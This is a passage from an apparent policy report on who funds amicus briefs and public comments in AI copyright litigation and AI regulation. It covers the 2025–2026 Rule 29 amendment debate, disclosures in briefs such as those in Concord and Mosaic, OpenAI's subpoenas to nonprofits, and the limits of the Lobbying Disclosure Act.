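The draft addressed that problem with the 25% test, which covered only money from parties but applied whatever the money was for. A think tank that had received a quarter of its revenue from a party would have had to disclose this in any brief it filed in that party's case. The advisory committee narrowly rejected the provision on 2 April 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Criticized Proposal Cut from Judiciary’s Amicus Disclosure Rule* (2025) reports.

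The committee's argument about burden does not explain why it left out the 25% test. An amicus would have had to check its income from only a few parties, and the committee considered that kind of search light. The committee gave no reason for the omission in its note on the final text.

In any case, the test would have missed many gifts that supporters of disclosure care about. Oracle gave the Internet Accountability Project at most $99,999, which would have reached 25% of the group's revenue only if it took in less than about $400,000 a year.

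The surviving requirement is a test of control. An amicus that is a legal entity must disclose whether a party or a party's lawyer has "a majority ownership interest in or majority control of" it, and must name any that do. Holdings count together, so three parties with 20% each would trigger the duty. The committee reasoned that whoever controls an amicus can control what its brief says.

The test is easy to apply to a subsidiary, but most think tanks and campaign groups have no owners. For them, the test depends on the meaning of "control", which the text does not define. A nonprofit would presumably have to disclose a party that appointed most of its board. But a party that supplied 60% of its income and held no board seats might argue that it did not control the nonprofit, so even the largest donor to an amicus could remain unnamed under the amended rule.

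### New members who pay for a brief

The longest dispute was over the member exemption. The committee wrote in its note that a funder can easily exploit the exemption, because it can "simply become a member at the time of making an earmarked contribution". The committee considered abolishing the exemption but decided against it for two reasons.

The first reason for the exemption was that an association speaks for its members, so it is hardly surprising that they pay for its brief. The second was fairness between large and small associations. A large association can pay from its general budget, but a small one may have to "pass the hat" when a case comes up, and without the exemption it would have to name everyone who contributed.

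The new-member clause was a compromise. It treated anyone who had joined an association within the past 12 months as a nonmember, so the association had to name them if they gave or pledged more than $100 for the brief. It did not have to name longer-standing members. An amicus that was itself less than 12 months old had to give its creation date but did not have to name its contributing members.

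This clause would have required disclosure of a company that joined a trade association in March and paid for its brief in April. A company could have avoided disclosure by planning a year ahead, but litigation often moves too fast for that, and the clause did not affect the long-standing members whom the committee most wanted to protect.

The advisory committee and the Standing Committee approved the clause in spring 2025. The Judicial Conference approved it in September 2025 and sent the package to the Supreme Court. The Conference's own Executive Committee then objected. According to the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026), it was concerned that an organisation's members might hesitate to contribute to a brief if doing so meant announcing their membership to the public. The Executive Committee's opinion carried weight because its chair had previously chaired the Standing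 Committee and it included a former chair of the advisory committee. In March 2026 the two rules committees voted to withdraw the whole package.

The advisory committee discussed the clause again in Charlotte, North Carolina, on 16 April 2026. According to the minutes attached to Eid's report, the argument for the clause was that a funder could disguise its role by joining a group and immediately helping to finance a brief in the group's name. The committee weighed this against the privacy of new members, who have the same rights as old ones. Groups that form in response to a pending case or a sudden public controversy might also have to disclose many names.

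The clause already dealt with much of that last concern by exempting groups in their first year. The concern would have applied mainly to an older group that suddenly gained many new supporters when an issue became prominent.

One judge on the committee said he was inclined to remove the clause because the reaction to it had been very negative and the extent of the problem it was meant to solve was unclear. The Justice Department's representative agreed. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, because nobody can count the new members who pay for briefs while the rule allows them to remain unnamed. A lack of known cases would be expected whether the practice is rare or common.

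Privacy is the better reason for exempting members. Naming a member who pays for a brief reveals that the person belongs to the organisation, even if they joined only a week earlier, whereas naming an outsider, as the rule already requires, reveals only the payment. Eid's report cites *NAACP v. Alabama* and two later Supreme Court decisions on the danger that revealing membership will keep people from taking part.

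The committee removed the clause by five votes to one, with one abstention. *Amicus proposals scrapped* (2026), a post on a California appellate law blog, quotes a Reuters report that called the vote unanimous. The report probably confused this vote with a later one at the same meeting, when the committee sent the revised package forward without dissent. The minutes do not name the member who voted against removal or give that member's reasons.

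The committee also decided not to invite comments on the revised text, because the public had already debated the issue of new members at length. The US Chamber of Commerce still commented on the committee's papers just before the meeting, too late for its submission to appear in the published agenda.

### The smaller changes that survived

Under the amended rule, an amicus would no longer have to name an outsider who gave $100 or less for a brief. The committee thought that the current requirement, which has no minimum, hampers crowdfunding and gives courts little useful information, because a gift that small does not buy control over what an amicus says. With the $100 threshold, the U.S. Alcohol Policy Alliance would have had to name only the GoFundMe donors who gave more than $100 for its brief. An amicus would still have to report any contribution from a party, however small.

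The amendment also rules out the narrow reading of "preparing or submitting" that Whitehouse and Johnson had feared. The new wording is "preparing, drafting, or submitting" a brief, which the committee said was meant to cover every stage. The amendment also covers pledges, so a donor could not avoid disclosure by promising to pay after the filing. Neither change would make it possible to trace money that passes through a coordinator, as in the Bradley Foundation example.

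Other provisions concern the amicus itself. At present it must briefly state its identity and its interest in the case. It would also have to describe its history and experience, and explain how its perspective will help the court. The committee had in mind groups with "anodyne or potentially misleading names". A group less than a year old would have to give its creation date, so that a court could spot one set up for the case. Neither provision identifies a funder, and a sponsor could avoid the second by using an older, dormant organisation. Their advantage is that they expose no donor or member, which may explain why they passed through the process almost unchanged.

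Finally, a party would have to report its own role if it knew that an amicus had failed to disclose it. The earlier wording could also be read as requiring the party to report undisclosed money from outsiders. In April 2026 the committee considered adopting that wider duty. The argument for it was that the court should find out if a party knows that a required disclosure is missing. But the appellate rules do not generally require one side to police another filer's disclosures, and the committee chose the narrower duty without objection.

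The choice matters when a funder is financing a party's case. Suppose the NRA had paid for an amicus brief in an appeal it was also financing for its New York affiliate, and the amicus had not disclosed the payment. Under this provision, the affiliate would have had no duty to tell the court, even if it knew. It would have had to disclose only if it had written, paid for or controlled the brief itself.

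### Where the amendment stands

The Standing Committee unanimously approved the revised package on 3 and 4 June 2026 and asked the Judicial Conference to approve the text at its September session and send it to the Supreme Court. It is unclear whether the Conference has done so. The official log of the original proposal, U.S. Courts' *Sen. Sheldon Whitehouse and Rep. Henry Johnson, Jr. (21-AP-C)*, has no entry after the June approval. The Conference accepted a stricter version in 2025, so a refusal would be surprising.

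The earliest realistic date for the amendment to take effect is 1 December 2027. By statute, the Supreme Court must send a rule to Congress by 1 May of the year in which it is to take effect, and the Court did not send this one in spring 2026. A U.S. Courts page projects December 2027 for a change to Rule 15 that is now in the same package. That page and others still give December 2026 for Rule 29, but they reflect the version that the committees withdrew. Until the amendment takes effect, the current Rule 29 applies. The amendment would not change the Supreme Court's own Rule 37.6.

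### What a drafter can learn from the result

The surviving proposals require disclosure of payment for a particular brief, control by a party, or the filer's own background. The two that failed would have exposed general support and membership, and a drafter who wants either kind of information for AI submissions should expect the same resistance. But the 25% test lost narrowly, and the committee's own reasoning about burden supports it. The objection to the new-member clause was about privacy, and a drafter might be able to avoid it by requiring an association to state how much of the money for a filing came from recent members, without naming them. Readers would then know to be cautious about whose views the filing represents.

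The control test survived, but it would be harder to apply to a regulator's docket. The committee could ask more about parties because an amicus has only a few names to check. An agency using the test would have to publish a similarly short list, perhaps of the companies that its proposed rule would regulate most directly. Without that list, each commenter would have to work out which of its backers had a stake in the outcome. The committee rejected such a broad search even for filers who have lawyers.

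## Checking what AI-related court briefs disclose now

The Supreme Court and the federal appeals courts apply their usual disclosure rules to amicus briefs about AI. But most AI cases are in federal trial courts, where no national rule requires an amicus to disclose its funding. A trade association can therefore file a trial court brief without the funding disclosure it would have to make on appeal.

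Trial judges have written much of the early law on AI training, and some of their rulings never reach an appeals court. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors whose books Anthropic had copied, five technology groups warned that companies usually settle once a judge lets a large class action go ahead, which leaves the legal questions unreviewed (TechNet, AI Progress, CCIA, Consumer Technology Association and Engine, *Brief of TechNet, AI Progress, Computer & Communications Industry Association*, 2025). Anthropic announced a $1.5 billion settlement the following month (Dayen, *‘Progressive’ Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases*, 2025). When a case settles this way, the trial judge may be the only judge who reads the amicus briefs on the main question.

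### Finding the rule that applies

An audit of a brief starts with the first page, which names the court. Rule 37.6 applies in the Supreme Court, and Rule 29 applies in the appeals courts. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which govern civil cases in trial courts, have no equivalent. They require an ownership statement from companies that are parties, but not from amici.

The trial judge decides whether to accept a brief. The Association of American Publishers, News/Media Alliance and STM, summarising the case law in their *Motion for Leave to File an Amici Curiae Brief* (2026), say that judges have broad discretion and use it generously, so an amicus need only show that its brief would be useful. That test doesn't cover funding, so an auditor has to check the court's local rules and any order the judge has made about amici in the case.

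Disclosure requirements for amicus briefs vary by district. In the District of Columbia, Local Civil Rule 7(o) applies Rule 29's funding disclosure requirement, so an amicus there must disclose the same information as on appeal. The Southern District of New York, where The New York Times is suing OpenAI and Microsoft, has no such local rule. The Northern District of California, where authors and music publishers have sued Anthropic, doesn't have one either. In both districts, the judge decides whether to require disclosure.

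In *Order re Amicus Curiae Briefs*, Judge Lin (2026), who sits in San Francisco, accepted five briefs in Anthropic's suit against the US Department of War and let others file on the same motion without asking permission. She set deadlines in the one-page order but did not ask about funding.

Judge Charles Breyer appears to have adopted the appeals courts' disclosure requirement for *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation*, in which authors are suing the AI company Databricks and its Mosaic business for training models on their books. He issued an order on amicus briefs in June 2026, and the Association of American Publishers, News/Media Alliance and STM cite that order together with Rule 29 as the basis for their funding statement.

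### Reading the statement and checking it

Funding statements usually appear in a footnote to the section where the amicus describes its interest in the case. In a trial court, an amicus normally files a motion asking to take part and attaches the proposed brief, so the statement could be in either document. The publishers' groups in the Mosaic case put it in both. An auditor who finds no funding statement in a brief should read the motion before concluding that the filer didn't make one.

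The auditor should then look for separate statements about money from a party, from outsiders and from the amicus's own members, and check whether any denial makes an exception for members.

The last step is to compare the disclosure statement with what is known about the filer's backers. An association's membership page is the easiest source, but membership changes, so the auditor needs a list from around the date of the brief. Some charities name their donors in annual reports, and private foundations must list their grants in public tax returns. A company named in one of these sources has a connection with the filer, but it may not have paid for the brief.

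### Trade groups that support AI developers

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing Anthropic for using song lyrics to train its Claude models. Three trade groups backed Anthropic in April 2026. CCIA represents communications and internet companies, NetChoice represents online businesses, and AI Progress represents AI developers. Their *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026) contains no statement about authorship, funding or membership, and does not describe the groups. If they disclosed anything, they did so in the separate motion for permission to file.

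Anthropic had belonged to at least one of the groups that supported it in *Concord*. When AI Progress answered the National Science Foundation's request for information on the AI Action Plan in March 2025, it listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Midjourney, Microsoft and OpenAI. That list was 13 months old when the groups filed, so an auditor would need to confirm that Anthropic was still a member.

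Knowing a group's members could also change how a judge reads the brief's evidence. To show that generative AI is useful, CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice described how Anthropic's Claude had helped NASA engineers plan a route for a Mars rover. They also mentioned Google models that help with mathematical problems and an OpenAI-powered app that describes a blind user's surroundings. They cited the companies' own web pages for these examples. All three companies were on AI Progress's 2025 list, but a judge could not learn that from the brief.

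AI Progress and CCIA had disclosed more in August 2025, in a brief to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. In that case, *Bartz*, they joined TechNet, Consumer Technology Association and Engine in declaring that nobody "aside from Amici and their counsel" had contributed money for the brief. Taken literally, this rules out payment by members, which is more than Rule 29 requires. The five groups also described AI Progress as a coalition of leading AI developers and linked to its full membership. They did not mention in the text that Anthropic was on the earlier list, so a judge who didn't follow the link could have missed the connection.

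The appellate brief also included the ownership statement that Rule 29 requires of corporate amici. The five groups certified that they had no parent corporation and that no public company owned 10% or more of their stock. This statement does little to help readers check who funds a trade association, which has no shareholders and depends on its members' money.

The footnote in *Bartz* cites Rule 29, and the groups most likely disclosed more there because they had to comply with that rule. But different law firms handled the two briefs, so the firms' habits may explain part of the difference.

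The three groups filed again in August 2026, this time in support of Databricks. Their second *Amicus Brief of CCIA, AI Progress & NetChoice* (2026) comes from the same law firm and reuses the headings and much of the text of the first. Its table of contents lists no section on who the amici are. If Judge Breyer's order did adopt Rule 29, the groups owed a funding statement in this case, and an auditor should look for it in the motion. Databricks was not on AI Progress's 2025 member list, so that list gives no reason to think AI Progress was speaking for one of its members.

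Disclosure would be more useful for AI Progress than for CCIA. A judge who did not know the name AI Progress might take it for a research institute, and a single sentence listing its eight members would have prevented that mistake. Disclosure would add little for CCIA, which has filed in copyright cases for years, since people expect technology associations to support technology companies.

### Publishers' groups that oppose AI developers

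The publishers' side discloses more in the same cases, but not everything that Rule 29 covers. In March 2026, the Association of American Publishers, News/Media Alliance, STM and the Authors Guild supported the music publishers against Anthropic. Their *Brief of Amici Curiae AAP, N/MA, STM, and Authors Guild* (2026) includes a footnote in which they deny that any party or its counsel wrote the brief or "contributed money intended to fund" it. The footnote does not cover money from anyone else. It would still be accurate if a record company that is not a plaintiff had paid for the whole brief, though nothing suggests that one did.

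The associations disclosed their financial interest in the first sentence of their brief, where they explained that their members license works to AI companies for training and operating AI systems. They feared that a ruling of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without permission, would disrupt that market. A judge would learn more from this about why they filed than from a funding footnote. Through these licences, some AI companies pay members of groups that oppose Anthropic, but no amicus rule treats a licence fee as funding for a brief.

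An auditor would still have to check for links to the plaintiffs. The brief gives the size and type of each association's membership, such as about 120 book, journal and education publishers for the Association of American Publishers, but names no members, so a reader cannot tell whether a plaintiff, or another company in its corporate group, belongs to one of the associations.

Three of the four associations (the Association of American Publishers, News/Media Alliance and STM) filed a brief against Databricks in August 2026 with almost the same footnote. It covers only the parties and their lawyers. The omission matters more this time because the associations' motion cites Rule 29's disclosure clause, which requires an amicus to state whether an outsider paid, even if the answer is no. The simplest explanation is that no outsider paid and nobody thought to say so, since one of the lawyers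 on the brief is the publishers' association's own deputy general counsel. But a court that enforced the clause strictly could ask them to complete the statement.

### One organisation, three different statements

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has supported AI developers in both kinds of court. In July 2025 it filed a brief in *Doe v. GitHub*, a Ninth Circuit appeal by programmers who are suing GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Public Knowledge* (2025) cites Rule 29 and states that no one other than "amici curiae, their members, or their counsel" paid for the brief or wrote it. EFF had more than 33,000 dues-paying members at the time, and the statement does not show whether any of them contributed specifically to this brief.

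As in Democracy 21's Supreme Court brief, the wording does not rule out payment by a member that is also a party. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups that filed in Anthropic's case in the D.C. Circuit, used nearly the same wording. They separately denied that a party's lawyer had written the brief, but not that a party had paid for it. There is no sign that any party paid for either brief. Both groups of amici could have closed this gap by adding a clause that denied payment by a party.

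EFF disclosed more in the trial court. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed in support of Anthropic in *Concord*, states that no party or party's counsel wrote or paid for the brief, and that no one "other than amicus or their counsel" contributed money. The footnote cites no rule and makes no exception for members. This two-sentence statement is the fullest in any trial court brief described here.

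Four months later, EFF and Chamber of Progress filed a joint brief supporting Databricks. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) has no funding footnote in its interest section, where EFF had put its earlier statements. The section describes Chamber of Progress as a tech-industry coalition and acknowledges that many of its partners develop generative AI, but names none of them. Dayen describes the coalition as supported by most of the biggest technology platforms.

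Funding matters more in this brief than in EFF's solo one, because EFF presents itself as speaking for people other than commercial stakeholders, while its co-signer, Chamber of Progress, represents commercial stakeholders. The cover lists only EFF lawyers, so a judge might want to know whether Chamber of Progress paid for their time. Even a complete Rule 29 statement would not have answered this, because the rule doesn't require an amicus to disclose its own contributions, and Chamber of Progress is one of the amici. An industry group that signs a respected nonprofit's brief is named on the cover, but it can fund the brief without disclosing that it did so or how much it paid.

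The table compares what seven of these briefs disclose about money.

| Amici | Court and case | Did a party pay? | Did an outsider pay? | Did other members pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet, AI Progress, CCIA, Consumer Technology Association and Engine | Ninth Circuit, *Bartz* | No | No | No |
| EFF and Public Knowledge | Ninth Circuit, *Doe v. GitHub* | No, unless the party is a member | No | No answer |
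| ACLU and CDT | D.C. Circuit, Anthropic's case | No, unless the party is a member | No | No answer |
| EFF | Trial court, *Concord* | No | No | No |
| CCIA, AI Progress and NetChoice | Trial court, *Concord* | No answer in the brief | No answer in the brief | No answer in the brief |
| Association of American Publishers, News/Media Alliance, STM and Authors Guild | Trial court, *Concord* | No | No answer | No answer |
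| Association of American Publishers, News/Media Alliance and STM | Trial court, *Mosaic* | No | No answer | No answer |

All three appellate briefs include a statement about outsiders' money, but only one of the four trial court briefs does. Seven briefs are too few to show how common each practice is. More importantly, none of them names a funder. Where the rule applied, the groups denied that outsiders had funded their briefs. Those denials are useful if true and complete, but they don't show who supports the groups in general.

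### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

If an amicus does not disclose its funding, a party to the case can try to find out with a subpoena, a court-enforceable demand for documents or testimony. OpenAI did this in *Musk v. OpenAI*, another case in the Northern District of California. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had sued over its move away from its nonprofit structure. In December 2024, Encode, a small nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws, asked to file an amicus brief supporting Musk's request to halt the change.

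Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote on X in October 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode about its funders and any contact with Musk. He said a sheriff's deputy had also come to his home one evening with a demand for private messages, including those with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI wanted his communications about SB 53, a California AI transparency bill that Encode had been campaigning for. Calvin wrote that Musk did not fund Encode and had never spoken to it, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Encode objected to handing over the private messages.

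Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on X that groups that enter a lawsuit should expect questions. He wrote that Encode had quickly sided with Musk without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a competing commercial interest. He called the subpoena a routine step and denied that it was about opposition to SB 53. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly expressed unease about the subpoena.

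NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, including Encode and the Midas Project, a watchdog that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI had asked for the group's funding information and a list of the journalists, congressional offices and others with whom the group had discussed the restructuring.

Kwon's question about money was reasonable. If Musk had paid for Encode's brief, the judge should have known, and in an appeals court Rule 29 would have required Encode to disclose the payment. OpenAI's demand for messages about a state bill is much harder to defend. Calvin's conversations with legislators might have shown who Encode's allies were, but OpenAI did not need those messages to learn who had paid for a brief.

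A disclosure rule might have avoided part of this dispute. Encode would have had to state in its first filing whether Musk or any other outsider had paid for the brief, and OpenAI would have had less reason to ask. But Kwon was also interested in Encode's general funding, which neither Rule 29 nor Rule 37.6 covers, so OpenAI could still have sent the same subpoena.

Unlike a footnote, a subpoena can reach general support, trace money through an intermediary and produce documents that would show whether a denial is true. But it is a poor substitute for a disclosure rule. Only parties to the case can use one, so Encode could not have sent one to a group that supported OpenAI. The answers go to the party that requested them, and the judge and the public may never see them. A small nonprofit may also have to hire lawyers to respond, and that cost could discourage it from filing again even if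 it has nothing to hide.

A subpoena recipient can object to a demand for documents. The party that sent the subpoena must then persuade a judge to enforce it, and the judge can narrow the request. A standard disclosure would give the judge a natural limit, because a party that already had a signed answer about funding would need to explain why it wanted more.

### Who finances lawsuits, and what governments file

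AI companies have asked for more disclosure in court, though not about amici. In September 2026, Anthropic, Amazon and others asked the federal judiciary to require disclosure of who provides litigation funding, in which an outside investor typically pays a plaintiff's legal costs in return for a share of any award.

A litigation funder has a direct financial stake in the result and may influence whether the plaintiff settles, but someone who pays for an amicus brief gets no share of an award and has no say over a settlement. A rule on litigation funding would therefore not require AI Progress or the publishers' associations to disclose anything about their briefs.

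The Northern District of California already requires something similar in proposed class actions, where a party must name anyone funding a claim. In a case like *Bartz*, the judge could therefore learn who was funding the authors' lawsuit but not the briefs against it.

The companies' request also serves their own interests. AI developers are usually the defendants in copyright cases, and litigation funders mostly back plaintiffs, so the companies would learn more about their opponents than they would reveal about themselves. That is no reason to reject the proposal. But if the companies believe that judges should know who is funding a case, they would find it hard to object to a sentence about who paid for the briefs on their own side.

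Amicus funding rules do not cover government filings. The United States has supported OpenAI's position on AI training in a statement of interest, which federal law lets the Justice Department file in any court where the country has an interest. Even on appeal, Rule 29 exempts federal and state governments from its funding disclosure. The exemption makes sense as far as payment goes, because taxpayers fund the work.

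A private group can still prompt a government filing. Dayen reported in October 2025 that Chamber of Progress had urged the Trump administration to intervene in copyright cases against AI companies. That request does not establish why the government took OpenAI's side. But an industry group that persuades the Justice Department to file gains a more influential ally than any amicus it could pay for, and no amicus funding rule would require the department to disclose the group's request.

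## Checking what regulators learn about who paid for a comment

A federal official who reads a comment on AI policy usually learns who signed it, but seldom who paid for it. No general federal rule requires commenters to name their funders, although the telecoms and workplace safety regulators have each tried to get this information. Lobbying reports and nonprofit tax returns contain some of it, but readers can rarely match it to a particular comment.

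One example of the problem is an October 2025 letter from the tech-industry coalition Chamber of Progress to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), asking for federal intervention in AI copyright cases. According to Dayen, the group estimated that AI companies could owe up to $1.5 trillion in copyright damages. It wanted an executive order telling the Justice and Commerce Departments to file amicus briefs or intervene in the lawsuits. If that failed, it wanted the White House to draft a law limiting damages. Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025) confirms that the letter was a public comment responding to an OSTP request for information.

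### The notice and the form

OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) invited companies, industry groups, academics, governments and the public to identify federal rules that hold back AI. All six of its questions were about those rules. OSTP did not ask respondents whom they represented or who had paid for their work. Unlike the Action Plan request earlier that year, the notice did not require a name. OSTP did ask for copies of, or links to, any data that was not widely published, so a commenter who relied on an unpublished study was supposed to supply it but did not have to say who had commissioned it.

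Commenters filed through regulations.gov, the government's shared website for rulemaking. OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a commenter types or attaches a comment and ticks a box to submit it as an individual, as an organisation or anonymously. The US Fish and Wildlife Service's *How We Handle Your Comments* lists the details that the site publishes if the commenter provides them, including a name, a place, an organisation and a "Submitter's Representative", whoever entered the comment on someone else's behalf.

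The form has no field for funding. Only the representative field might reveal outside help, and it covers uploading a comment, not writing one. A law firm that uploads its client's letter belongs there, but a firm that writes the letter and lets the client upload it does not.

Agencies also differ in what they do with the identity details they collect. *Federal Rulemaking*, a 2019 study by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the agencies it examined did not clearly explain to users how they post this information. So when no organisation appears beside a comment, a reader can't be sure that the commenter left the field blank.

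Occasionally a comment contains an accidental clue about who was involved in it. The government's copy of the March 2025 response from AI Progress has "Avoq" in its file name. Avoq is a Washington public affairs firm that is not mentioned in the letter. Someone at the firm may have submitted the letter, but the file name doesn't show who wrote it or who paid for it.

### What filers volunteer

The remaining source is the filer's own text, where organisations on the OSTP docket mostly introduced themselves by their purpose or their membership. Hedger (2025), in *Comment for the Record*, described NetChoice as a trade association of "leading internet businesses". CCIA's *Comments of Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2025) opens with the claim that the association's members are at the forefront of AI research. Readers can identify the industry from either description, but not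 which companies pay most.

The R Street Institute (2025) introduced itself as a nonpartisan, nonprofit research organisation. Its slogan, "Free Markets. Real Solutions.", indicates its general outlook, but a reader would have to look elsewhere to learn whether AI companies support it.

Critics of the industry introduced themselves similarly. Public Citizen's *Comment on OSTP’s Request for Information* (2025) describes the group as a consumer advocate with more than a million members and supporters. Vitale (2025), writing for CreativeFuture, described a coalition of more than 500 companies and organisations and nearly 300,000 individuals who promote creative work. Such figures suggest wide support but don't show where the money comes from. A group with a million supporters may depend on small gifts or on a few large ones, and a coalition of companies and individuals may get nearly all its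 money from the companies.

### Why the Lobbying Disclosure Act misses comments

The Lobbying Disclosure Act makes lobbyists register and report their clients and spending. The Chamber of Progress letter seems to be the kind of communication the Act was meant to cover. The Act, as set out in United States Code's *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (2021), defines a "lobbying contact" to include a written communication to a covered official about an executive order, a regulation or any other federal policy. Everyone who works in the Executive Office of the President, including OSTP, is a covered official.

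But the definition has 19 exceptions, and at least one applies to almost any comment on a public docket. One covers replies to a Federal Register notice that invites communications from the public, if they are sent to the official designated in the notice. OSTP's notice designated a website instead, and Chamber of Progress addressed its letter to Kratsios, so on a strict reading this exception might not apply. But another exception covers "a written comment filed in the course of a public proceeding", regardless of the addressee. The Act does not define a public proceeding, but a docket that is open to everyone and posted online surely qualifies.

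There is a reasonable case for not making filers separately report what they asked for in a comment, because anyone can read it, whereas a private meeting leaves no public trace unless the lobbyist reports it. That case doesn't extend to who paid, since publishing the comment does not publish the funder's name.

The exceptions also affect who has to register. An organisation must register only if it exceeds a spending or income threshold and has at least one lobbyist, meaning someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying over three months. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, 2025) puts the current threshold at $16,000 a quarter for an organisation with its own lobbyists, and at $3,500 in income from a client for a lobbying firm. Because comments are not lobbying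 contacts, a think tank could file fifty of them a year, at any cost, without having to register.

Even without these exceptions, the Act would miss many comments at most agencies, because career staff read and summarise many of them. Outside the White House, the Act covers mainly political appointees and the most senior officials.

A registered group may still have to report what it spent on a comment. According to the guidance, an exempt communication counts as "lobbying activities" if it supports other communications that are lobbying contacts. If Chamber of Progress's lobbyists also met White House staff to press for the executive order, the group would have to include the cost of its work on the comment in the spending it reports each quarter.

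Readers of the report could not identify the work done on the comment. A registrant lists the issues it lobbied on, the bills or executive actions concerned, the agencies it contacted and the lobbyists it used. It gives one total for the quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000 and not divided by issue or agency. The report might mention AI and copyright, list OSTP and give a total of $200,000. The comment could account for half of that amount or none of it.

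Officials have a right to more information in a meeting than on a docket. If a covered official asks, a lobbyist who makes an oral contact must identify the client and say whether the lobbyist is registered, while a commenter has no such duty. The right would be of limited use with Chamber of Progress, because when a coalition hires lobbyists, the Act treats the coalition, not its members, as the client.

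### The provision that reaches behind a trade group

One provision goes further, requiring a registrant to name any outside organisation that contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter to the registrant's or its client's lobbying and "actively participates" in planning, supervising or controlling that lobbying. Before Congress broadened the provision in 2007, it covered only organisations that planned, supervised or controlled the lobbying "in whole or in major part". A federal appeals court later upheld the provision.

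A member must meet both conditions, so money alone is not enough. The Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, who collect the reports, consider a member passive if it only pays dues, attends general meetings, occasionally supplies technical information or states its view on the same terms as every other member. They consider it active if it helps choose the lobbyists, set legislative priorities or design the strategy, or if it sits on a committee responsible for lobbying decisions. Their guidance does not have the force of law, but it shows filers how the two offices intend to apply the Act.

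Under this test, Google could pay Chamber of Progress far more than $5,000 a quarter and remain unnamed. Adam Kovacevich, the group's founder, told Axios (*Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition*, 2021) that companies contribute money but do not sit on the board or vote on policies. The National Law Review's profile, *Chamber of Progress*, adds that corporate partners have no veto over the group's positions. If the group works this way in practice, its partners are probably passive.

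Dayen reports, however, that Kovacevich used to lobby for Google, that several colleagues and board members worked there with him, and that leaked emails show continuing coordination between the company and the group. This coordination could amount to active participation if Google regularly helped to plan the lobbying. Occasional informal advice would not, provided Google had no authority to direct the group. Old working relationships don't prove that Google did either. Only the two organisations know the facts that determine whether the report should name Google.

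A registrant can leave even an active participant out of the report if the client's public website lists the organisation as a member or contributor. The registrant may give the web address instead, unless the organisation plans, supervises or controls the lobbying in whole or in major part. The guidance suggests that about 20% of the control is enough to count as a major part. The website option saves paperwork, but readers can't tell which of the listed organisations helped to design the strategy, which is the most useful fact.

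The Act also treats people and organisations differently, because the provision doesn't require information about individual members or donors. A company that pays for an AI safety group's lobbying and helps to direct it must be named in the report or on the group's website, but a billionaire who does the same may remain anonymous.

Despite its gaps, the provision is better than the amicus rules in two respects. First, under the guidance, a contribution "may take any form" and may be direct or indirect, while Rule 37.6 covers only money. Second, if a company hires a lobbying firm that subcontracts the work to another, the guidance requires the subcontractor to identify both the company and the firm that pays it. The two offices describe the Act's policy as disclosing the "real parties in interest", meaning those whose interests a filing serves, whoever's name is on it. A similar rule for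 amicus briefs would have required the groups in the Bradley Foundation example to identify who was behind the coordinator.

The Act is stricter about foreign money. A registrant must name any foreign entity that finances or subsidises the client's activities in major part, even if the entity takes no part in the lobbying. The registrant must also disclose the amount of any contribution above $5,000 that the entity makes to the lobbying. The first requirement resembles the 25% test that the appellate rules committee rejected, since general support can trigger it. Congress has therefore accepted that large-scale funding alone can justify disclosure, but only when the funder is foreign.

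### What the lobbying totals leave out

POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by a government watchdog group, estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than in the same quarter of 2025. The three had spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

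Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than AI labs do. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any Big Tech company. For the first half of the year, Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, gives $3.53 million for Anthropic and $2.22 million for OpenAI, against about $6.5 million for Google and $5 million for Microsoft. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) gives a first-quarter total of $20 million for 11 technology companies and their trade associations.

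The published totals do not fully agree. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $3.17 million in the second quarter, and that Anthropic alone spent more than Nvidia. But POGO found that the three companies' spending rose by 22% between the second and third quarters, which implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million. That would leave nearly $3 million for Nvidia, more than Anthropic can plausibly have spent.

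Double counting is one possible explanation. A company with its own lobbyists must include payments to outside firms in its total, and those firms report the same money as income, so adding the two sets of reports counts it twice. Companies may also use different definitions of lobbying. The Act lets some registrants apply the tax code's definition to the executive branch. Their totals then include state lobbying and appeals to the public, which the Act's own definition leaves out.

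Even a perfectly consistent total would be little help to someone reading a comment. A reader cannot tell from Anthropic's $3.53 million whether the company spent anything on a comment of its own, or on one from a coalition it belongs to. The reader also cannot tell what the company wanted, and POGO notes that some AI companies favour more oversight. A trade association reports its spending as its own, without dividing it among the members whose dues paid for it. An organisation that sends comments but makes no lobbying contacts may not appear at all.

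### Nonprofit tax returns

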